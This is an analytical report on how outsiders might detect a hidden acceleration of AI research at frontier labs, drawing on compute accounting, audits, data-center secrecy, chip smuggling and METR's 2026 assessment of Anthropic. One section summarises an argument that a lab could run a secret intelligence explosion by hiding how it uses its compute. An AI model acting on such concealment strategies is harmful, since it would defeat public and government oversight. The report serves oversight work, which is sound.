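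Chan and colleagues note that larger training runs or wasteful use of chips would also raise the share. They suggest combining the share with data on how compute is distributed, which could show whether the extra money went to training or to running agents. Even together, these measures would not reveal a software-only acceleration in which a lab kept the same staff and chips, divided its compute as before, and got more from each experiment.

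Compute efficiency is the metric most likely to reveal that case. If the compute a lab needed to reach a given level of performance had been falling tenfold each year and then suddenly fell a hundredfold in one year, its research would have sped up by most definitions. Measuring this properly may require training extra models. Going by Ho's argument about scale, some of the gain could come from larger training runs instead of faster research.

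Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider confidential reporting for the more sensitive metrics, possibly with only industry totals published. Totals would protect individual companies but could conceal an acceleration at one of them. If five labs used equal amounts of compute for internal agents and one doubled its use, the industry total would rise by only 20 percent. The doubling would be visible to a government that received each lab's figures, but not to the public.

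### Audited accounts of compute

In November, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed a much more complete system in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, meant to verify that labs have slowed down by moving compute away from improving their models. The same accounts would show a lab moving compute toward that work, so outsiders could use them to look for an acceleration.

The process starts with a database of everything a company's chips do. Each entry would record the type of chip, the hours used and who ran the job. Entries for research would include the code and data, and entries for inference would include the model and the number of tokens. If an agent started an experiment, the database would link the agent to the experiment, so the company could count the experiments AI systems launch as well as the compute the agents themselves use.

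The company would then convert its chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, estimate how much capacity was idle, and classify the rest using both AI and human judgment. Dean and Larsen would count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. Anthropic's safety share might therefore be smaller under their definition than under Anthropic's own.

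In an invented example, capabilities research takes 64 percent of a company's compute, serving customers 19 percent and idle chips 7 percent. Classifiers that check for misuse and research that doesn't improve capabilities take 4 percent each. The last 2 percent serves customers but also produces data the company trains on. The residual method would count 79 percent as research because it can't separate idle chips and misuse checks from research.

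The company would publish such a breakdown perhaps every two weeks, after a third-party auditor had checked it. The report would include an estimate of the error, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures first in the safety framework that California law requires of large developers, and later in financial disclosures or another channel where false reporting has serious consequences.

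With a report every two weeks, outsiders could learn of a large reallocation within a month or so, much sooner than they can now. Anthropic's compute split for the first half of 2026 became public almost four months after the period ended, and its July snapshot came out after about two months.

Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of this system too weak to verify a slowdown, since companies would be under strong pressure to report favorable numbers. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. This figure is best understood as a goal, because it comes from an argument about how an audit would work rather than a trial at a lab.

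If the 6 percent means six percentage points of a company's total compute, the true value of the 64 percent in the example would lie between 58 and 70 percent, a far narrower range than the 40 to 95 units in the residual example. A doubling of research compute would be obvious, and any change of more than 12 points between two reports would exceed their largest possible combined error. The accounts would be less reliable for small categories. An error of six points is larger than the entire 4 percent for non-capabilities research, so that share could double and outsiders could not distinguish the change from error.

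### What better accounts would add

For Gan's formula, outsiders could get the lab's compute (K) from an estimate of its total capacity, and the share used for research (x) from audited accounts. The accounts would not show φ, the productivity of that research, which reflects AI help and better ideas.

Knowing research compute would still help outsiders estimate φ indirectly. Suppose audited accounts show that a lab's research compute grew by 50 percent, while tests of its models show that its pace of progress doubled. With Gan's baseline exponent of one half, the added compute accounts for a 1.22-fold speed-up, leaving a factor of about 1.63 for everything else. If the exponent is 1, the compute accounts for a 1.5-fold speed-up and the remaining factor is 1.33. Either way, the lab sped up more than the added compute alone can account for. The tests would have to include the lab's unreleased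 models.

The accounts would help show whether a lab is adding compute to serve customers or to do more research, which look the same from outside. If a lab rents a large data center and the share of its compute that serves customers stays the same or rises, business growth is a good explanation. If nearly all of the new compute goes to internal agents and experiments, the lab is clearly putting more resources into research. This would be much stronger evidence of research effort than the rental contract, but it wouldn't show what the effort achieves. The agents might be doing useful research, repeating each other's work or just helping the lab keep up its old pace as new ideas get harder to find.

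The opposite mistake is also possible. Chan and colleagues point out that a lab could automate most of its research and still have to wait for people to do one essential task. Automating that task might then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. An outsider looking at the compute accounts could see years of rapid growth in research agents with little effect on progress, and then almost no change in the accounts when progress sped up.

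Evaluators with access to much more than compute figures have had similar difficulties. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. Labs could object to publishing a detailed breakdown of research compute for the same reason, since it could show competitors which kinds of work a lab considers worth the compute. A lab might publish its total research compute but refuse to disclose how much of it goes to AI agents.

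## What companies could hide

A lab that wanted to keep a surge in research private could try to hide its hardware or just the hardware's purpose. Companies often keep new data centers secret at first, but the secrecy rarely lasts until the centers open. Hiding the purpose is easier because outsiders know little about how labs use their chips.

### Secrecy in data-center development

Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before describing a project. Two researchers in Virginia found such agreements in at least 25 of the 31 data-center projects they surveyed, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Elected officials in Louisiana have signed at least 54 nondisclosure agreements since early 2024, though not all concern data centers.

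Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* describes the secrecy around a project in the small city of Beaver Dam. In December 2023, the local development corporation signed an agreement with an unknown company, Balloonist LLC, that barred the corporation from revealing that the project existed. The following July, the city council approved an agreement with another unknown company, Degas LLC. The development corporation announced a "potential data center project" in February 2025 without saying whose it was. A news report identified Meta two months later, and Meta confirmed its role in December 2025, two years after the first agreement.

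The data center should open in 2027, so outsiders knew the likely owner at least 20 months before any chips could run there. Balloonist had also signed an agreement with the city of Menomonie, so anyone who had connected the company with Meta had a lead on a second project.

In Boyce, Louisiana, the public had less warning. The developer, Applied Digital, used the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel" in agreements dating back to December 2024. The state announced the $3.6 billion campus in May 2026, about a year before its first operations could begin.

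Secrecy agreements with officials can also fail to keep a secret. Huangpu (2026), in *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements*, describes a Pennsylvania county commissioner who signed one after his lawyer said the state's open-records law made it pointless. The only confidential fact he learned was that Amazon would use the site, which he said everybody knew once Amazon had bought the land and the deed was on record. In a township elsewhere in the state, a developer's lawyer said several companies were interested in a site and the developer would choose one after the zoning approval. In such cases, there may not yet be a final user to conceal.

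In 2026, Microsoft (March), Amazon (October) and OpenAI (November) promised to stop using nondisclosure agreements for data centers. Saxena (2026) points out in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* that the pledges don't always cover partners and contractors. Partners on one OpenAI project, for example, have two confidentiality agreements with a Wisconsin state agency. OpenAI also promised to publish the water and power use of its US data centers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs*. Outsiders could learn far more from monthly figures for each site than from one annual total.

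### Records that other parties keep

A company can ask officials to stay silent, but it still has to get land, power and equipment from someone else. Nondisclosure agreements conceal what Meta will pay for electricity at its large data center in Louisiana, but the project's scale was still obvious because the power company, Entergy, needed a regulator's approval. Newsday reports that the plan includes three gas plants with a combined capacity of 2,262 MW, more than the 1.9 GW OpenAI had at all its sites at the end of 2025.

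| Record | What it revealed | What it left hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Property deed | Amazon's purchase in Pennsylvania | What Amazon will run there |
| Regulator's approval | Gas plants for Meta in Louisiana | What Meta pays for power |
| Air-quality permit | Backup generators at many US sites | Whether the company will build everything in the permit |
| Grid application | Requests for 474 GW in Texas | Which projects are real |
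| Supplier's accounts | The size of CoreWeave's largest customers | What those customers do with the chips |
| Securities filing | Anthropic's rental from SpaceX | How Anthropic divides the chips among its uses |
| Satellite images | Cooling equipment at Huawei's Horinger campus | The chips inside and who uses them |
| Trade data | Servers that China imported from Malaysia | Who bought them |

To hide a large project completely, a company would need secrecy or false records from nearly all of these parties. Outsiders need only a few records they can compare to detect it. How much they can learn this way is disputed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them the number of chips, their type or their power use.

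### Huawei's campus in Horinger

Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia is a good test of that objection. The campus is publicly known, since work began with an official ceremony in October 2023. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) tried to establish how much AI computing it provides.

Satellite images show three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the north zone have few cooling towers. AI servers tend to have more than ten times the industry-average power density, so Cottier and Bye concluded that these buildings probably don't contain powerful AI chips. An outsider who counted buildings without checking the roofs for cooling towers would have overestimated the site's AI computing capacity. The other two zones have four finished buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment.

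Epoch AI then reduced the capacity by about a quarter because only 76 percent of the area's server racks were occupied, according to a published figure. It counts three buildings as operational. The latest image of the fourth was from August, but the local government reported in a September notice that the building had passed a completion step. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers and expects the building to start operating in late December.

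The images contain no information about the chips, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that a chip takes four months to put into operation. They arrived at 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. As a check, they calculated that the site would have used about 11 percent of the 910C chips sold, which they consider plausible.

Cottier and Bye's total of 81,000 H100-equivalents has a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. They put Colossus 2, the largest US site, at about 14 times the central estimate, so the campus is far smaller even at the top of the range, where the ratio is about eight. But Huawei could have half as many chips as the central estimate, or one and a half times as many, without contradicting the evidence. Heim and Pilz were therefore right about what images alone can show, but images combined with sales estimates and local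 records are precise enough for some purposes. Cottier and Bye also think the campus probably serves many kinds of users, and they don't estimate how much of it Huawei uses for its own research.

### Servers from Malaysia

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, which gives smugglers a strong reason to hide shipments. But the exporting and importing countries each record the same trade. Juniewicz compared Malaysian and Chinese figures for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

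The servers cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, which is typical of AI servers, as Stewart (2026) notes in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. At those prices, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 21,000 to 40,000 of them. If smuggling explains the gap, the gap is visible because smugglers misled only one of the two customs authorities. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, so importers there had less to hide.

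Epoch AI says the pattern doesn't prove diversion. Trade statistics often don't match for innocent reasons, for example when goods pass through a third country. Some of the servers might also have contained the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could sell to China without a special license until April 2025.

Investigators can get firmer proof by tracing individual shipments, but they find much less this way. In October 2026, Malaysia seized $12.2 million of AI servers falsely declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). C4ADS (2026), a research nonprofit, identified 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total. Each amount is less than half a percent of the gap in the trade data.

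Evidence on smuggling shows that a lot of hardware can go undetected. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, slightly more than SpaceX's AI division had at the time. The 90 percent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling is missed. Epoch AI thinks that anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of it may have been detected.

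A frontier lab would find it harder to hide that much compute because its chips are concentrated in large sites, while dozens of resellers spread the smuggled chips among many buyers. Smuggling hides where chips are and who has them, but not that they exist, because they still appear in Nvidia's sales.

### The argument for a secret acceleration

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an informal 2025 essay, argues that a company might not need to hide any hardware to keep an intelligence explosion secret. The writer defines an intelligence explosion as a period of extremely fast progress that begins when AI systems take over much of AI research, and considers a secret one "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

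The essay argues that a company would have built most of its data centers before the acceleration started. It could then run AI agents that do research in these data centers, which would look the same as those used to serve weaker models to customers. If the acceleration lasted only a few months, it might be over before outsiders could notice and respond.

The company would also have reasons to keep quiet. It might fear that a foreign state would steal the model, that competitors would speed up, or that its own government would intervene. It would have less need to sell its best model if using it for research was more valuable.

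The long lead times for new data centers support the point about construction. But the argument works only if the lab can speed up its research a great deal with the compute it already has. A lab that uses 70 percent of its compute for research can increase that amount by at most 43 percent without new hardware. By Gan's formula, this would make research about 20 percent faster, and the lab would have to cut off every customer, which outsiders would notice. A much larger hidden acceleration would have to come from getting more out of the research compute, which outsiders can't see.

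### Objections and replies

One objection to the idea that a company could hide its progress is that AI companies constantly need to raise money, which is easier with an impressive product. The essay's guess is that an intelligence explosion might cost $10 billion to $100 billion, with anything from $70 million to $2 trillion plausible. But private investors have funded projects on that scale before, such as the $54 billion Gorgon gas project in Australia, and the company could keep selling weaker models.

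This objection is now weaker for at least one lab, Anthropic, whose roughly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments exceeds the essay's main range. But Anthropic also has $900.9 billion of compute commitments and needs rapidly growing revenue to meet them. It could probably finance a few months of secrecy, but not several years without competitive products.

Another objection is that foreign intelligence agencies, particularly China's, would probably discover the acceleration anyway, so the company's own government would have less reason to demand secrecy. The essay doesn't address this objection directly. An agency that found out might well keep the discovery to itself, so the public could still remain uninformed.

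Leaks are a more serious problem, because more people have something to reveal as a project grows. The essay argues that AI systems would do much of the work, so fewer employees would need to know. Outsiders might also dismiss an employee's warning as hype. Pointing to huge data centers wouldn't make the warning more convincing, since companies are already building them. Someone might notice that a lab had far more inference compute than its public models needed, but they would have to use the residual method, with all its errors.

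In the comments, one reader argued that a whistleblower would need proof, such as research results, internal correspondence or records of the model at work. The writer became somewhat more optimistic that people could believe whistleblowers, and suggested that potential whistleblowers consider in advance what evidence would be convincing.

Another commenter doubted that progress would jump suddenly and thought the evidence so far was against secrecy. The commenter added that if only one or two companies could make a breakthrough, outsiders would at least know which ones to watch. The writer answered that progress could be smooth inside a company and still look sudden outside. If a lab releases its best model every six months and its pace doubles, each release will be twice as big a step as before. Outsiders would then notice within about half a year, provided the lab kept releasing its best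 models.

That condition seems less likely to hold than it did in 2025, when the essay said that labs rarely had internal models much better than their public ones. In November 2026, Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI did have such models. But the number of people who told her about them is good evidence that secrets of this size leak.

### What the law requires

US securities law makes it much riskier to lie about research than to say nothing. A company can't make false statements to investors about important matters or mislead them with half-truths, but it has no general duty to publish everything they would like to know. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* that pure silence doesn't violate the main rule against misleading statements.

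Suppose a listed lab tells investors that it rented a data center to serve customers, when its managers intend to fill it with research agents. If the difference matters to investors, the lab risks lawsuits and penalties. Anthropic's statement that it moves chips between serving customers and its own work carries much less legal risk, because it would be true of almost any split.

Investors can sue a company if its prospectus contains an important false statement or omits a fact that the law requires, usually without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Listed companies also have to describe known trends that are likely to materially affect their results. A lab that diverted enough chips from serving customers to hurt its revenue would probably have to disclose this, but it might have nothing to report if it moved the same number from ordinary experiments to AI agents, because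 its revenue might not change.

Private labs can't lawfully deceive their investors either, but they don't have to publish quarterly accounts, so outsiders have fewer statements to check.

### Ordinary reasons for secrecy

Most companies that keep a data center secret have motives unrelated to research. An industry representative told Huangpu that land can become more expensive when sellers learn that a large company is interested. Developers also want to keep their plans from competitors, and Saxena adds that they want to protect financing terms and engineering designs. Critics suspect that some developers hope to avoid local opposition until it is too late to stop the project.

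Securities law can be a reason for secrecy. According to Michigan Public, Applied Digital's chief executive told NPR that plans for a new campus could affect the company's share price, and that nondisclosure agreements keep local officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules. The concern is reasonable, but the agreements aren't essential, since one Louisiana parish attracted a $10 billion data center without them and published the full contract.

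Nondisclosure agreements are so common that they are weak evidence of anything unusual. If the Virginia survey is representative, about 81 percent of data-center projects involve them. Even if every lab hiding a research surge used one, an agreement would be only about 1.24 times as likely with a hidden surge as without one. An observer who put the probability of a hidden surge at 20 percent would raise it to at most 24 percent after learning of an agreement.

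Nondisclosure agreements with towns could become more informative if the recent pledges make them rare. If only 20 percent of ordinary projects used them, a project with something to hide could be up to 5 times as likely as an ordinary one to have an agreement. But a lab hiding only the purpose of its chips would have no special need for an agreement with the town, so the true ratio would probably stay much closer to 1.

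## A test: the acceleration measured at Anthropic in 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the only case in which an evaluator with inside access has measured an acceleration. It compares Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress in the previous 19 months. Outsiders therefore had about a year to notice a change before METR published its findings on November 5, 2026.

### What METR found inside the company

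METR's team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, and did the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic. One team member had turned down a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

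METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks with clear answers. METR is uncertain how far this result applies to messier real-world work. AP (2026) made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025.

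| Estimate | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyze the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure is lower across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise was only catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

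A single exceptional model could also make progress look faster. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in spring 2026, scored far above its predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a one-time jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace, could explain the public models' scores. Scores from unreleased models rule out that explanation. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits METR's chart quite well. The lasting speed-up could therefore be somewhat smaller than 1.9.

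METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also reports that AI working on its own can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version.) The redactions also cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public can partly check that scores rose faster, but has to rely on METR's judgment about why. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

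Anthropic's public statements had been less informative. In its August risk report, the company described AI's effect on the speed of its research as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version, but the public wording was also consistent with a speed-up of 1.3.

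METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July 15 models were low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Why training compute is an unlikely cause

METR is confident that Anthropic did not start scaling up its training runs much faster than before. A faster scale-up could have made its models improve faster even if its research had not changed. METR had Anthropic's data on training compute for each domain, including reinforcement learning, so it could check directly for a change in growth.

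Outsiders can do a rougher version of this check. Cotra treats a model's capability as its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose training compute had been growing fourfold a year, like Anthropic's spending, and software efficiency tenfold, as Ho estimates for the field. Effective compute would then have grown 40-fold a year. If benchmark scores rise by the same amount with each doubling of effective compute, doubling the pace of progress would require effective compute to grow 1,600-fold (40 × 40) a year.

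With software still improving tenfold, training compute would have had to grow 160-fold in a year. Anthropic's spending grew much more slowly than that. The company could also have put a larger share of its compute into final training runs. At OpenAI in 2024, those runs used about a tenth of research and development compute. If Anthropic's share was similar, moving all of its research and development compute into final runs would have given them ten times as much, but only once. Combined with fourfold growth in total compute, that would be a 40-fold increase, a quarter of the increase required.

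The check is much less decisive if the true speed-up was small. At 1.3 times the old pace, training compute would have needed to grow only about 12-fold, which one unusually large training run could provide. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, gives a rough guess of around 10^27 calculations for the model's training. That is roughly in line with the long-run industry trend, although it could be above Anthropic's own trend.

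### What Anthropic and OpenAI spent

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The quarterly figures are more useful because a long-run average can hide a recent change. The table compares the compute spending implied by Anthropic's filings with a trend that starts at the 2023 average and grows fourfold a year.

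| Quarter | Compute bill | Fourfold trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $1.5 billion | −4% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.4 billion | $4.1 billion | −18% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.6 billion | $5.8 billion | −4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | $8.2 billion | +20% |

Spending was already growing about 3.9-fold a year from 2023 to the second quarter of 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured. It grew fourfold over the following year, which includes most of the acceleration's first nine months. In early 2026, while Anthropic's models were improving unusually fast, its compute bill was below the trend.

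The bill rose above the trend only in the third quarter, and higher prices may explain the increase. It was about $1.7 billion above the trend, which is also how much extra Anthropic would have paid for short-term compute at the 50 percent premium in the earlier example.

Outsiders also got these figures late. Those for the first half of 2026 became public with Anthropic's prospectus on October 26, and those for the third quarter followed a week later, days before METR's assessment. An analyst without an inside source could not have compared the quarters in the table during the summer. The wider hardware record, including the size of the largest data center, showed no clear break either.

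OpenAI's spending is harder to test for a break because there are fewer figures. It rose 2.4-fold in 2025, and the company expects it to roughly triple in 2026, to $50 billion. The faster growth could be a small acceleration or ordinary year-to-year variation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* warns that the evidence is too thin for stable trend lines. It also notes that OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, while the company's plans for 2027 could imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year.

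### The growth of research agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's use of coding agents changed much faster than its spending. Willison (2026) describes a company chart of the median researcher's daily agent use in dollars. Daily use rose from about $50 in April to $150 in June, stayed almost flat into July, then reached roughly $600 by late August. That is a 12-fold increase in less than five months, or a doubling every five to six weeks. The final rise was faster, which fits Epoch AI's finding that use was doubling about monthly.

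Willison's best guess is that OpenAI's staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, research at the company changed substantially within weeks, with the help of a model outsiders had not seen.

The sums were still too small to noticeably affect OpenAI's total compute spending. If OpenAI had 3,000 researchers who each used $600 of agents a day, their use would be worth about $660 million a year, or 1.3 percent of the $50 billion the company expects to spend on compute. The actual cost would be lower if the chart uses the prices that outside developers pay, but higher if a few heavy users raise the average far above the median.

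In this example, if agent use doubled every month and total spending didn't change, it would grow from 1.3 percent of compute spending to about 10 percent in three months and 84 percent in six. OpenAI would then have to buy more compute, take it from other uses or slow the growth of agents. An outsider watching purchases would see nothing unusual for most of those six months, and might never see anything unusual if OpenAI took the compute from other research.

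OpenAI's figures don't establish that its research sped up. A researcher who runs 12 times as many agents may get only a little more done, particularly if the agents still have to wait for experiments. But the contrast shows how quickly a lab can change its way of working while its compute spending follows its earlier trend.

### What outsiders could tell by spring 2026

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked for signs of an acceleration shortly after Anthropic introduced Mythos. He considered benchmark scores, revenue, researchers' productivity and compute prices, and concluded that an acceleration driven by Anthropic might be starting but that it was too early to tell.

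| Evidence | What Todd reported in spring | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index | Mythos appeared to bring six months of progress in two | METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue | Growing eightfold a year | Growing 7.5-fold a year by August |
| Anthropic researchers' productivity | 4 times higher by their own estimates | About 12 times higher by their own estimates |
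| H100 rents | Up 30 percent in four months | Up nearly 60 percent in the year to November |

Estimates of Mythos's score on Epoch AI's public benchmark index put it roughly on the existing trend, while Anthropic's index showed a jump. Todd suggested that Anthropic's version might contain more coding and agent tasks. A reader replied that the two charts were not independent tests, because both used the same Anthropic data and one just converted it to Epoch AI's scale.

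Todd also predicted from Anthropic's index that Mythos could complete six-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability, which again represented about six months of progress in two months. The previous Claude model, Opus 4.6, had been on trend or slightly below it at that level of reliability. Because only one model was unusual, Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke or an unusually large training run. He suspected the latter partly because Mythos cost about five times as much to use and might be five times as large.

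Todd's estimate of AI's contribution was also modest. He doubted researchers' own reports and preferred the estimate of Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who thought AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Since progress also requires compute, Todd calculated that this gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. This doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's later result, because AI's contribution could have grown between spring and October.

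Revenue did grow faster. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August. Their combined revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 7.5-fold in 2026.

Part of this increase comes from combining two companies that grow at different rates. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total. Suppose Anthropic had $1 billion of the combined $6.5 billion at the start of 2025. If OpenAI grew 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold each year, combined revenue would grow 4.5-fold in 2025 and 5.7-fold in 2026, even though neither company's growth sped up. The actual 7.5-fold rate is higher, but better products, more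 effective sales or greater willingness to pay could explain the difference without faster research.

H100 rental prices were the only hardware signal in Todd's analysis that moved at about the right time. He wrote that these prices had usually fallen about 30 percent a year, so a rise of 30 percent in four months was a large change. He also noted that the popularity of Anthropic's coding tools could explain the rise.

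Outsiders who kept following Anthropic's model reports could have come much closer to METR's estimate than Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. According to Mowshowitz, one of Anthropic's system cards (the technical reports it publishes with new models) put the speed-up on its index at about 1.7, and METR raised this to 1.9 by adding internal models. The system card for Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

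Anthropic also reported, in *When AI builds itself*, that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. These disclosures were imperfect, but unlike Anthropic's total compute bill, they concerned model quality and research work.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR's claim that AI caused the speedup is less certain than its finding that progress sped up. The speedup may instead have come from Anthropic adopting a better training method later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best ECI score increased by 90 percent in April 2024, around the time companies began to emphasize reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

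In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that this earlier acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no similar change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. On this account, each company sped up once, and Anthropic's doubling might come mainly from training reasoning models on a large scale.

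This would help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers. It also fits METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025. But METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist had not seen, and still judged that AI caused most of the current acceleration. Future scores could help distinguish between these explanations. A one-time improvement in training would keep progress at the new rate, while growing help from AI should speed it up again unless something else slows it down.

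Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, offers an objection that depends more directly on hardware. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic could also have increased the compute it uses for experiments. If AI made researchers more productive, the company would have a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli uses a formula by Greenblatt:

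software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Tadepalli argues that accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than 50 percent. If labor and compute rose by the same factor, labor would account for 55 percent of their combined effect on a logarithmic scale, given the exponents. Taking 55 percent of the 80 percent that METR attributes to AI gives about 44 percent.

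The spending record would not have revealed the acceleration, but it limits where the extra research compute could have come from. In the earlier example, doubling the overall pace with fourfold growth in training compute requires software progress to be about 2.6 times as fast. If research labor and research compute rose equally above their old trends, each would need to be about 2.6 times its trend value. Anthropic's total bill was on or below its trend until mid-2026, so most of the extra research compute would have had to come from other uses.

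Anthropic probably didn't use enough compute to serve customers for a shift of that compute to research to explain the speed-up. Its compute costs were 251 percent of revenue in early 2025. If serving customers cost no more than the revenue they brought in, it took up at most 40 percent of the compute bill, leaving at least 60 percent for research and other work. Even if Anthropic had moved all of that 40 percent to research, its research compute would have risen only 1.67-fold above trend. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make software progress about 1.26 times as fast and account for a quarter of the speed-up.

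This calculation is rough because Anthropic may have served some customers at a loss, and spending is not the same as computing capacity. But it suggests that extra research compute contributed less than in Tadepalli's calculation, unless Anthropic's compute became much cheaper or its earlier split was very different.

Cotra estimates that AI may have to make researchers about 10 times as productive to double overall progress. She first calculates that software progress has to become two to three times as fast. Because experiments also need compute, research labor then has to increase four- to ninefold in her simple model. She raises the estimate to about tenfold because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Her figure is close to the 12 times that staff members reported, but those reports are informal and may be too high.

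### Effects that may still appear

This test covers only one company, and METR's estimate of the speed-up is uncertain. If the true figure was 1.1-fold, the lowest from the different analyses, there was little acceleration for spending to reflect. Even a twofold speed-up is modest compared with the 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year that Davidson and Ho discuss. A larger acceleration could lead a lab to seek compute more urgently.

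Anthropic may also have only begun to respond. If its leaders decided to buy more hardware because of what they saw in Mythos, large chip orders might not appear in suppliers' and buyers' accounts until late 2026 or early 2027, and new data centers would take longer. The above-trend bill in the third quarter could be an early sign of this response, but Anthropic's revenue was also growing quickly, and the price of short-term compute can explain the excess.

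The next few quarters will provide a better test. If the fourfold trend continues, Anthropic's compute bill would reach about $16 billion in the first quarter of 2027. A much larger bill, after adjustment for price, would suggest that the company was expanding its compute faster than before. To connect that expansion to the acceleration, an outsider would still need to know how much of the compute served customers and how much went to research.

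Benchmarks may become less useful during the same period. METR notes that models increasingly score close to the maximum on Anthropic's tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. If research speeds up further while models are near the top of the available tests, their scores could still flatten.
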